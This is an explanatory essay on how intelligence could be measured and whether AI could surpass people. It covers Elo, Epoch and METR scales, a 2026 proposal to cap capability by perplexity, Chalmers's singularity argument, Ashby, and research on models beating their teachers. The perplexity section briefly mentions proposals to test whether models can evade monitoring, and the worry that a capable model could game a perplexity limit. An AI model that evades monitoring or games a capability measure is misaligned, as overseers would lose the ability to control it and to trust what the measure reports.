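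where R<sub>A</sub> and R<sub>B</sub> are the two ratings.

| Lead in rating | Expected score per game |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 50.14% |
| 100 points | 64% |
| 200 points | 76% |
| 400 points | 91% |

A lead of one point is worth about 501.4 points out of 1,000 games, which nobody would notice. But these units add up in a way that can be checked. If Ada leads Ben by 100 and Ben leads a third player, Carl, by 100, the formula predicts that Ada will take 76 per cent of the points against Carl, and they can test this by playing. Adding 1,000 to every rating changes no prediction, so the zero is arbitrary. The ratings therefore form an interval scale, to the extent that the predictions hold.

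The Elo scale measures chess results, though, and chess skill has a limit. The game has a finite number of positions, so a perfect way to play it exists. Suppose that a strong program plays a perfect opponent, draws 99 games in every 100 and loses one. The opponent scores 50.5 per cent, which is a lead of 3.5 Elo points. The perfect player could be far more able in every other respect, and the ratings would still hardly differ. In noughts and crosses, where any attentive adult draws every time, the lead would be zero. We could set up Elo ratings for almost any contest, but each contest would have its own ceiling.

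### Scores for AI systems

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, tries to get round the ceilings by joining many tests together. Its Epoch Capabilities Index rests on item response theory, which educational testers developed so that they could compare pupils who had sat different exams. The theory assumes that the score of a model m on a benchmark b (a standard test for AI systems) follows an S-shaped curve:

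score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−α<sub>b</sub>(C<sub>m</sub> − D<sub>b</sub>)</sup>)

- C<sub>m</sub> is the model's capability.
- D<sub>b</sub> is the difficulty of the benchmark. A model whose capability equals it scores 50 per cent.
- α<sub>b</sub> sets how steeply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty.

A computer then finds the values that best fit all the known scores. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, not every model has to take every test. If models X and Y never took the same benchmark, other models that took both X's benchmark and Y's can link them.

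The zero and the unit of Epoch AI's scale are conventions, as they are for Celsius. Epoch set them by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5. On an earlier version of the scale, Epoch estimated that the best models gained about 0.6 units a year, the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. That difference is roughly 13 points on the present scale. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, and newer models have since scored higher.

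On this scale, a model that scored 170 would be as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the two gains in ability would be equal only if the S-shaped curve is the right one. Stretching the top half of the scale and changing the curve to match would fit the same test results equally well, so the distances depend partly on the assumed shape of the curve.

It also needs a steady supply of harder tests, because old ones stop distinguishing between good models. Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test from 2020. GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent, GPT-4 reached 86.4 by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 in 2025. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so no model can score much above 93 per cent without cheating.

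METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, uses working time as its unit, which sounds more natural. Its researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and run AI agents on the same tasks. Agents usually succeed at tasks that take people a short time and fail at those that take people a long time. METR fits a curve to the results to estimate the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. This length is the agent's 50 per cent time horizon. In early 2025 the best models had horizons of about an hour.

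Hours have a true zero, so a four-hour horizon is twice a two-hour one. But the horizon measures human working time, and doubling that need not mean doubling anything in the machine. *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence*, a 2025 forum post, objects that METR's long tasks also require more specialised knowledge and harder problem-solving than its short ones. The horizon therefore depends on both stamina and skill, and doubling it from one minute to two may be a different sort of gain from doubling it from one day to two.

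Horizons also depend on timing people at the same tasks, which gets harder as models improve. METR's first estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, was about 14.5 hours, but the range ran from 6 to 98 hours because the model could already do nearly all the tasks. Longer tasks would help, but somebody would have to pay experts to spend weeks on each one. More money wouldn't extend the measure beyond the human level, because a task that no person can do has no human completion time, and a machine that could do everything people can do would have no finite horizon. The unit therefore can't measure the minds above human level that this argument is about.

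*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* suggests testing machines on problems that nobody has solved. A machine that solves one has done something no person had done, which can show that it is ahead of people but not how far ahead. A problem may have stayed open for 50 years because it was extremely hard or because few people cared.

### The dispute over perplexity

The choice of a unit became a practical matter on 30 November 2026, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that AI companies limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, with capability measured by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. The limits would loosen as safeguards improved. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026)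 reports that OpenAI calls perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ" and that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, took the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity measures how surprised it is, on average, by what actually comes next. If p<sub>1</sub>, …, p<sub>N</sub> are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that really occurred, then

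perplexity = (p<sub>1</sub> × p<sub>2</sub> × … × p<sub>N</sub>)<sup>−1/N</sup>

Suppose the text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of 64 is 4, so the model's perplexity is 4. It did as well as if it had been guessing among four equally likely tokens each time. A better model that gave them 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4 would have a perplexity of about 2.5. Researchers usually report the logarithm of the perplexity, called the loss, which is also lower for better models.

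OpenAI's chief scientist had made the case for the measure a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argues that engineers mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large amount of text. If so, better prediction improves the source of that intelligence. He also published OpenAI's own figures, which companies rarely release.

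Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's curve in return, but he saw drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss measures a model after pretraining, the first stage of training, and misses the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and learns from its successes. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures Kaplan used. The capability scores come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index.

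| OpenAI model | Loss after pretraining | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 are level on loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on the index, a bigger gap than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. The two measures also rank some models differently, since GPT-4.5 is better than o3 on loss but worse on the index. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through. Kaplan concluded that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". He would rather combine an index of finished models with tests of whether they can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research.

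These results don't quite contradict each other, because one number describes a half-finished model and the other describes what users get. But the size of the discrepancy matters. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov looked at reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, the Epoch score still rose about half as fast as it did for the best downloadable reasoning models overall. He isn't sure that this holds for the leading companies' models. If it does, about half of the progress in the Epoch score would continue even if perplexity reached a limit.

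The measure itself also has problems. Each company computes loss on its own data, so one company's 0.90 can't be compared with another's. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fix this fairly easily with a shared set of texts, and they support the proposal as one measure among several. They are more worried about cheating. A model that never produced the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet its perplexity would be infinite, because a single probability of zero makes the probability of the whole text zero. They also note, as Pachocki did himself, that nobody knows the lowest achievable perplexity. Text is partly unpredictable, so there must be a floor, but until someone finds it, we can't say whether a fall from 0.90 to 0.88 covers a tenth of the remaining distance or nearly all of it.

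Perplexity is an odd measure of how far machines exceed people because it ranks people so low. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues had people guess the next token in ordinary web text, and even small language models of the time did better. By this measure, machines passed us when they could still barely hold a conversation. A perplexity limit could still slow companies down, but somebody would have to use other tests to decide what "relative to people" means.

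Sources also disagree about when progress sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 per cent acceleration in its index to April 2024, and mentions a 40 per cent acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February, roughly seven times as fast. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, score nearly the same on this measure. It also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though its author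 doubts this.

Whether progress accelerated depends on the unit used to measure it, because the claim compares the size of gains in different periods. Everyone in this dispute agrees that the 2026 models are more capable than those of 2023. They disagree about how much of the improvement happened when, and ranking the models by capability can't settle that because a ranking doesn't show the size of each gain.

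### Chalmers's induction

Suppose that somebody does find a good unit, and that a machine one unit above the ablest human is possible. Chalmers gets from there to superintelligence by mathematical induction, which proves something for every whole number by showing that each number passes it on to the next. He calls the first AI+ AI<sub>1</sub> and its creator AI<sub>0</sub>, and writes δ for the difference in intelligence between them. The argument then runs as follows:

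1. If there is AI+, there is an AI<sub>1</sub>.
2. Whenever there is an AI<sub>n</sub>, it will, absent defeaters, create an AI<sub>n+1</sub> that is more intelligent than itself by at least δ.
3. If this series never stops, it reaches AI++.

Step 3 depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Suppose successive machines score 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. If we replace each score x with x / (1 + x), the same machines, in the same order, score 0.5, 0.67, 0.75, 0.8 and so on, and none of them ever reaches 1. The gains shrink towards zero, so there is no fixed δ that every gain reaches. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works on one measure of intelligence, there is almost certainly a rescaled measure on which it fails.

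His remedy is to admit only measures that agree well enough with our intuitive sense of how far apart minds are. He also suggests treating δ as a ratio and defining superintelligence as some fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times, so that enough steps must reach it. But this requires a ratio scale, and IQ, Elo and the Epoch index all lack a true zero. It is also unclear whether intuition can help. We have some sense of the distance from a mouse to a person because we have met both, but the argument requires adding up distances between minds far above us, which nobody has a sense of.

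### Diminishing returns

Step 2 is harder to defend. It rests on the proportionality thesis, which Chalmers says could fail in three ways. Intelligence might have an upper limit, more intelligent systems might not be better designers, or the returns might diminish. In his example of diminishing returns, a 10 per cent gain in one generation might lead to only 5 per cent in the next, then 2.5, and so on.

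The gains multiply, so after two generations the total is 1.10 × 1.05 = 1.155.

| Generations | Gain in this generation | Total gain over human level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 5% | 15.5% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 18.4% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 21.3% |
| No end | – | 21.4% |

Every machine in this series is more intelligent than its maker, and the series never ends, but every machine in it is less than 22 per cent above the human level. A slightly better mind could therefore be possible at every generation even if superintelligence is not.

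It would be hard to tell from early results which series we were in. Suppose instead that the gains were 10 per cent divided by the number of the generation: 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on. The first two gains are the same as before, but this series has no upper limit. It would double human intelligence after about 620 generations. A hundredfold gain would take about 6 × 10<sup>19</sup> generations, so the lack of a limit would make little practical difference.

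Drew McDermott made this objection in its general form. He called Chalmers's argument unsound because a series of increases, each exponentially smaller than the last, reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that McDermott had overlooked a definition. Each machine in the argument exceeds the last by at least δ, so the increases can't shrink towards zero. Chalmers is right about the logic, but the objection still applies to step 2. If real improvements shrink in this way, some generation will be unable to produce a successor better by δ, and step 2 is false. Chalmers agrees that critics may question that step, and says that the prospects for a full singularity may depend largely on it.

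He supports the thesis mostly by observing that, among people, small differences in design ability seem to lead to large differences in what they design. His example is Alan Turing, who designed a computer where an average person would have designed nothing important. He thinks a 10 per cent gain in the relevant abilities would probably bring breakthroughs that made the next gain larger than 10 per cent. The example shows that a little more ability can make a great difference to the product. But the thesis is about how much more able the next designer will be, and a computer is not a more intelligent successor to Turing.

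A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences at Berkeley parodied the argument for an intelligence explosion. A superteacher is a teacher trained to surpass every existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone expects one. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better teachers, and that the brain's capacity may eventually bring diminishing returns. He adds that a defender of the original argument can say AI design is different. That may well be true, but then the conclusion depends on facts about AI design rather than on the form of the argument.

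### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

David Thorstad, a critic of the singularity hypothesis, thinks those facts support the opposite conclusion. He argues that good ideas become harder to find, and cites the history of computer chips as evidence. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for decades, but economists estimate that keeping up this pace took 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

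He also expects bottlenecks. If a tenth of the work of building a better AI is experiments that can't be sped up, even infinitely fast thinking on the rest would make the whole job only ten times as fast. Physical limits on chips and energy are further bottlenecks.

Another of Thorstad's reasons is that exponential growth in computing power has tended to bring only linear gains in performance. In chess, for example, each doubling of computing power has added a roughly constant number of Elo points. This is a serious point, but it depends on the unit. Elo points are logarithmic, so every extra 100 points multiplies a player's odds by about 1.8. If we measure a program's strength by its odds against a fixed opponent, strength has grown exponentially too. Thorstad's evidence therefore shows diminishing returns in Elo points but steady returns in odds, and we can't tell from chess which scale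 resembles intelligence.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, writing for the research group Forethought in 2025, argued that growth need not stop when ideas get harder to find. Their unit is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much a developer can get out of a given amount of computing power. Unlike intelligence scores, computing power has a true zero. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Each doubling of efficiency may take more research than the last, but if AI systems do the research, each doubling also gives them more capacity to do it. Progress accelerates when r is above 1, because the extra capacity outweighs the extra difficulty, and slows down when r is below 1.

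Eth and Davidson thought r could plausibly be above 1, at least for a time. Thorstad's bottlenecks still apply, because testing a new idea takes computing power as well as thought. Even a large r describes only software efficiency. To convert a thousandfold gain in efficiency into a difference in intelligence between minds, we would again need to know how much more capable a system becomes when it gets a thousand times as much out of the same hardware.

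## Can people build a mind abler than their own?

Even if a mind above human level is possible, people may be unable to build one. An old objection is that a machine can do only what its designer put into it. The mathematician Ada Lovelace gave the best-known version in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

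Turing replied in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that machines often surprised him, because he gave them instructions without working out everything that followed. He thought the objection assumed that anyone who knows a fact instantly knows all its consequences. The rules of chess fit on a page, but learning them doesn't tell you the best move in every position. Turing also proposed writing a program that resembled a child's mind and educating it with rewards and punishments. He expected its teacher to have little idea of what was going on inside it.

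Answering the objection requires a machine that does better than its designer and an explanation of where the improvement comes from. Surprising the designer isn't enough, since a program with a bug can do that too.

### The stoker and the furnace

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals, tried to explain how people could build a mind abler than their own. In 1952 he raised the problem at one of the Macy conferences, where the early cyberneticians met, and asked in an article whether a mechanical chess player could outplay its designer. His fullest answer is *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956), reprinted in the chapter *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius* of his collected papers.

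Ashby thought that intelligence is mostly selection, so on his view a genius is someone unusually good at rejecting bad ideas. Producing ideas is easy, because any random process will eventually produce all of them. He calculated that if we read the left and right turns of colliding molecules as a code, a cubic centimetre of air spells out a given 13-symbol equation more than a hundred thousand times a second. A child who doodles will also write a true equation eventually, but will write false ones just as readily. When the child learns mathematics, the false ones stop.

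The designer objection then becomes the claim that a machine can select only what its designer made it select. Ashby compared this with what a medieval engineer might have said about levers and pulleys, that no machine can give out more work than a person puts in. But a stoker can keep a whole factory running by shoveling coal, because the coal releases far more energy when it burns than he uses to lift it. Energy is conserved both when he lifts the coal and when it burns.

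Selection can also happen in two stages. Suppose that you need a plumber and know only two, Brown and Green. Choosing Green is a one-bit selection, because you have picked one possibility out of two. Your secretary then finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the telephone directory, which is a selection of

log<sub>2</sub>(50,000) ≈ 15.6 bits.

Your one-bit choice has set off a selection more than 15 times as large, although you never knew the number.

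Bits measure how many possibilities a selection rules out, not how hard the selection is. The secretary doesn't become abler than you by looking up a name in an alphabetical list. Still, the example refutes the general principle behind the objection, because a process's output can depend on more than its designer supplied.

Ashby had also built a machine, the Homeostat, that selected its own settings. It had four connected units, each with a needle. Whenever the needles failed to settle in their central positions, the machine switched to another of about 300,000 random settings, and it kept switching until they did. Ashby had supplied only the random settings and the test for success, and hadn't worked out which settings would be stable.

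At the 1952 conference, the engineer Julian Bigelow objected that randomness adds no information. He was right about the random numbers themselves. If a thief tries random combinations on a four-digit padlock, his guesses contain no information about the right one. But when the lock opens, he learns which of the 10,000 combinations is right, and so gains about 13.3 bits of information from the lock. The Homeostat likewise got its information from the needles. The editor's introduction to Ashby's papers concludes that the true designer of such a machine is its builder together with the environment it learns from.

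The program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at board games by playing against itself, given only the rules. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that, under the standard mathematical theories of information, it learned almost nothing, because the rules and the learning method are both short and everything else follows from them. They reject this conclusion because those theories assume an observer with unlimited computing power. They argue that for an observer with limited power, computation can create information worth learning. Their proposed measure of this information, epiplexity, is roughly the amount of structure such an observer can extract from data. This is close to Turing's point about consequences, since a limited mind can learn a great deal by working out what its own premises imply.

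Ashby expected critics to say that random search takes too long, and he took this more seriously than the objection about design. Suppose a solution has a thousand parts, each with a hundred possible values. Testing every combination would take 100<sup>1,000</sup> trials, which no computer could complete. If you can test each part separately, you need only 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 trials, which take a little over a day at one per second. Most real problems are somewhere in between. Ashby thought many social and economic problems could at least partly be broken up this way, but he admitted that nobody had properly studied the matter.

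Ashby's method also needs a test for success. In his example, people want a society with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and at least £500 a year for every family. Anyone can check whether a society meets those conditions without knowing how to create one that does. His argument works whenever people can recognise a solution that they couldn't have found, but not otherwise.

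Ashby's reason for wanting such a machine is less convincing. He observed that tests had found few people with IQs above 150 and none above 200, and concluded that human intellect has limits, as human muscles do. But because IQ scores are ranks, the lack of scores above 200 is no evidence of a limit. He made the same mistake when he predicted that an amplifier as powerful as a worker's engine would give its user "an I.Q of a million".

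### Von Neumann's threshold

The mathematician John von Neumann argued in a 1948 lecture that machines above a certain level of complexity can make others as complex as themselves or more so. This can seem impossible, because a car factory contains all the instructions for a car and a lot of other machinery. Von Neumann accepted that machines below that level can make only things less complicated than themselves.

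His imagined machine has three working parts and a set of written instructions:

1. A constructor builds any machine that the instructions describe, using parts from its surroundings.
2. A copier duplicates the instructions without carrying them out.
3. A controller runs the constructor, then the copier, and puts the new copy of the instructions into the new machine.

If the instructions describe the constructor, copier and controller, the machine builds a duplicate of itself. If they also describe an extra device, the offspring has that device and is more complex than its parent. A random change in the instructions passes to every later generation, so such machines could evolve.

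The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch added in 1952 that such a machine could also learn, and so could make other machines better suited to their environment than it was.

A machine can become more complex without becoming more intelligent or better at any task. Von Neumann showed only that a creation need not be simpler than its creator. Some process, such as Ashby's variation and selection, still has to produce the description of a useful extra device.

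Kelly suggests a different sort of threshold in The Technium's *The Paradox of Up-Creation*. He doesn't think a frog could invent a mind greater than its own, and he doubts a chimpanzee could. He sees no proof that people are above the level needed, though they assume they are. Perhaps we differ from chimpanzees mainly in being able to imagine a level we can't reach.

This is a fair warning against inferring that we can build a greater mind because we can imagine one. However, Kelly's main example of a creator exceeded by its creation is evolution, which made human minds without having a mind itself. So a process doesn't need a minimum level of intelligence to produce a greater intelligence.

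Chess programs are also evidence against a general barrier to building something abler than its makers. They have usually played much better than their programmers, which Kelly notes many people once thought impossible. But people might be able to build machines that surpass them at one skill after another and still be unable to build a single mind with all of those skills.

### Methods that can be extended

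Chalmers's argument avoids the question of where a machine's intelligence comes from. It starts with a machine of human level and asks what its builders will do next:

1. If there is AI, builders will have produced it by an extendible method.
2. If they produced it by an extendible method, people will soon be able to extend that method.
3. Extending the method will produce AI+.
4. So if there is AI, there will soon be AI+, absent defeaters.

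An extendible method is by definition easy to improve, so Chalmers says that lines 2 and 3 follow immediately and only line 1 needs support.

Line 2 follows, but line 3 follows only if the method can be extended far enough. Improving a method might raise AI from the level of an average person, where Chalmers's "AI" begins, but only to a level well below Einstein's. Such a method would be extendible by his definition but would never produce AI+. We could define an extendible method as one that can be improved until it produces a system more capable than the most capable human, but then line 1 would be much harder to establish.

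He defends line 1 by comparing ways of creating intelligence.

| Method | What people get by doing it better | Clearly extendible? |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Children who are no more intelligent | No |
| Brain emulation | A closer copy of the same brain | No |
| Direct programming | A program with fewer faults and better parts | Yes |
| Machine learning | A system that learns more, or learns it better | Yes |
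| Artificial evolution | Better variation and selection over more generations | Yes |

Reproduction is the standard way of making human-level minds, but Chalmers observes that getting better at sex doesn't give people more intelligent children. Genetic engineering might one day make reproduction a method that people can improve to produce more intelligent minds.

Brain emulation has a similar limitation. An early emulation might perform worse than the original brain, and making it more accurate would then make it more intelligent, but only until it matched the brain. Emulation is Chalmers's main reason for expecting human-level AI, but the method seems to stop at that level.

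He answers that emulations would help people find another method. Researchers could run them on faster hardware or in large groups, modify them, and perform experiments on them that would be impossible on a living brain. He therefore needs only a weaker version of line 1, in which the first human-level AI either comes from an extendible method or soon leads to one.

The other three methods are easier to extend. Programmers can usually improve a program in several ways, and researchers can change a learning algorithm or run it longer. Chalmers doubted that direct programming would be the route to AI. Today's leading systems come from machine learning, and their developers have repeatedly improved them with more data, more computing power and better algorithms.

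Past improvement shows that people have been able to extend a method, but whether they can keep extending it is an empirical question. Chalmers finds it implausible that people's capacity to create intelligence runs out exactly at human level, as an opponent could claim, for much the same reason that he doubts intelligence itself has a limit there. It would be a strange coincidence, unless some feature of the method limits the minds it produces to their makers' level, as learning from human writing might.

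### Three objections from critics

The engineer Igor Aleksander argued that to design a system more intelligent than a human, people would need complete knowledge of themselves and a complete psychology. Chalmers replied that people could emulate a brain by brute force and develop the theory afterwards. Evolution and machine learning might also produce intelligence that works quite differently from ours, in which case we wouldn't need knowledge of ourselves.

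Experience has supported this reply. Developers train language models without a complete theory of the human mind or of the models, and parents have always had children without such a theory. People can build a machine they don't fully understand, though it may be harder to control.

Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher and AI researcher, used the theory of computation to argue that ordinary AI could never lead to superintelligence. Ordinary computers belong to a class that can compute whatever a Turing machine can, given enough time and memory. A more powerful class, which exists at least in theory, could solve problems that no Turing machine can, such as deciding for any program whether it will ever stop. His reason was that a machine in the lower class can never create one in the higher class. He also argued that humans belong to the higher class, so ordinary AI could not even reach our level.

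Chalmers's best reply is that intelligence doesn't depend on computational class. If humans are in the lower class, then mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein are all in it, and it may also include minds much more intelligent than Einstein's. A mind that makes slightly fewer mistakes than the most able human doesn't need a new kind of computation.

He also sees little reason to think that humans belong to the higher class. If we do, his reply to Penrose applies again, and builders could use the same natural processes. Even an ordinary computer might build a machine of the higher class if it could manipulate those processes in the world around it. The theory rules out only the computer creating such a machine using nothing but its own resources and digital inputs and outputs.

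Drew McDermott's objection that no method can be extended forever is probably true, but it doesn't affect the argument for a single step above human level. Chalmers adds that he never expected one method to lead all the way to superintelligence, because he thinks more intelligent systems would find better methods.

### Can an imitator beat its teachers?

The designer objection has a modern form that concerns language models, which learn mainly by predicting what people wrote. On this view, a model that imitates people perfectly should be exactly as good as they are, and improving its predictions would make it imitate people more closely without making it think better.

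In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this with chess. They trained small models, each with 50 million adjustable numbers, on human games from the website Lichess to predict the next character in the written record of a game. The training data did not include pictures of the board, the rules or the players' ratings. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on players up to 1300, and a third on players up to 1500. The researchers then rated each model by having it play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set at three strengths.

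The first two models reached ratings of about 1500. This put the first model about 500 points above the best players it had learned from, and by the Elo formula it should score about 95 per cent against them. The third model was no better than the best players it had learned from.

The result depended on a setting called temperature, which controls how a model turns its predictions into moves. At a temperature of 1, a model moves the queen 40 per cent of the time if it predicts that 40 per cent of players would do so. Near zero, it almost always plays the move it predicts is most likely.

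Zhang, Zhu and their colleagues proved that a perfect imitator can't beat its best teacher at a temperature of 1, if all the teachers face the same positions and contribute equally. Suppose that there are *k* teachers and that R(f<sub>i</sub>) is the average reward that teacher i earns. The imitator's reward is then

R(imitator) = (R(f<sub>1</sub>) + … + R(f<sub>k</sub>)) / k,

and an average can't be higher than the highest number in it. So the objection is right about pure imitation.

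At a low temperature, however, the model's output is in effect a vote among its teachers. The vote removes their mistakes if they all make different ones, but makes matters worse if they share a mistake. Here is an invented example of each case.

| | Scattered mistakes | Shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Players who choose the best move | 40% | 30% |
| Players who choose the most popular bad move | 10% | 50% |
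| How often an exact imitator plays the best move | 40% | 30% |
| How often it does so if it always follows the vote | 100% | 0% |

The gains in the chess experiment came mainly from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the first model's chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points per position on average, but by more than 5 in some. This makes sense if weak players often play reasonably until they make a serious blunder. Their blunders differ, so the vote avoids many of them.

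Voting may also explain why the third model failed. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, the games of players rated up to 1500 showed less variety than those of the weaker groups. Zhang, Zhu and their colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a stronger player who makes random errors, but that random errors don't account for the difference between players rated 1500 and 2000. The 1500 players may lack knowledge that the 2000 players have, in which case voting among them could not supply it.

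This is a problem for anyone who hopes to surpass the ablest humans by averaging their judgments, because experts in a field often share the same training and blind spots. Zhang, Zhu and their colleagues say that their experiment gives no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert.

But a slightly abler mind doesn't require new solutions. They also proved that an imitator can beat a single teacher who usually knows the best answer but sometimes responds at random. An imitator that copied everything about Ada except her random slips would dominate her.

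### Combining what people know

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, studied three ways an imitator can beat its teachers, one of which is removing their errors. They invented a world of fictional people and places, gave simulated experts partial and often mistaken knowledge of it, and trained language models on what the experts wrote.

When the experts made independent errors, the vote worked even better than it had in chess. With 100 experts who each knew only 20 per cent of the facts, the model answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly.

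If most people share a misconception about a specialist subject, a majority vote gives the wrong answer, but a model can still learn the right one if specialists write about the subject more often than other people do. For example, most remarks about contract law might come from lawyers, even though most people aren't lawyers. When the simulated experts mostly wrote about what they knew, a model trained on enough experts got nearly all the facts right, even though each expert knew only 1 or 10 per cent of them.

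This kind of selection bears on the hardest version of the argument, that one mind can match both the best algebraist at algebra and the best diplomat at diplomacy. No human brain shows that this is possible, but a machine that learns from both experts might do it. In the experiment, though, the specialities were only collections of facts, which are much easier to learn from text than a diplomat's judgement.

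The third way is to combine facts that different experts knew separately. Suppose one expert knows which country a person comes from and another knows that country's capital. The model then has to name the capital of the person's country. A model that answered directly got 34 per cent of such questions right, while simple shortcuts would have got 20 per cent. When it wrote out the intermediate step first, it got more than 60 per cent. Abreu and colleagues note that none of this covers the discovery of entirely new skills.

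### Learning from success

Developers now train models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as well as by imitation. A model writes many attempts at a problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This is very close to Ashby's method, with the model supplying the variation and the program doing the selection.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, questioned whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new. They compared models before and after this training using pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, an original model with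 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead after 128 attempts.

Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made models quicker to find solutions they could already produce, but reduced the range of problems they could solve. They found no fundamentally new ways of reasoning in the trained models.

A high pass@*k* score can be a weak sort of ability, though. A model that solves a problem in 2 per cent of its attempts will solve it at least once in 128 with a probability of

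1 − 0.98<sup>128</sup> ≈ 92%.

A model that can't tell which of its attempts is right is of little use to anyone without an answer key. Given enough attempts, even random typing would produce every proof, as Ashby's air molecules illustrate. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this, but they chose numbers of attempts that were practical to run, and checked by hand that many of the original models' correct answers came from sound reasoning. So their result is good evidence about where the solutions came from. But a person who went from solving a problem once in 50 attempts to solving it nearly every time would surely have become abler.

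There is a more serious limit on what a model can learn from its own successes. Common training methods score each attempt against the others in its group:

A<sub>i</sub> = (r<sub>i</sub> − r̄) / (σ + ε)

Here r<sub>i</sub> is 1 if attempt i is correct and 0 if not, r̄ is the group's average, σ is its standard deviation, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If one of eight attempts succeeds, it scores about 2.6 and each failure about −0.4, so training makes the successful answer more likely. If all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

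In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) got round this with a small amount of teaching. They found problems that a model could barely solve or just failed to solve in 256 attempts, gave it a few worked solutions from a teacher, and then resumed reinforcement learning. Across five models, the average share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. But the method needs a teacher who can solve the problems, and above human level there would be no human teacher.

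A model may be able to learn to solve problems that were beyond it if the problems get harder gradually. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained very small models on artificial arithmetic problems, so they knew exactly what was in the training data. The original training included only problems with 2 to 10 steps. Reinforcement learning on problems of that length made the models more reliable but didn't let them solve anything new. Training on problems with 11 to 14 steps, which the models could sometimes solve, also improved their results on problems with 15 to 20 steps, which they had almost never solved before. Starting with much harder problems was less effective.

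They suggest repeating the process, since problems that were once too hard become suitable for training as the model improves. If this kept working, it would be an extendible method in Chalmers's sense, and each stage would only need to improve slightly on the last.

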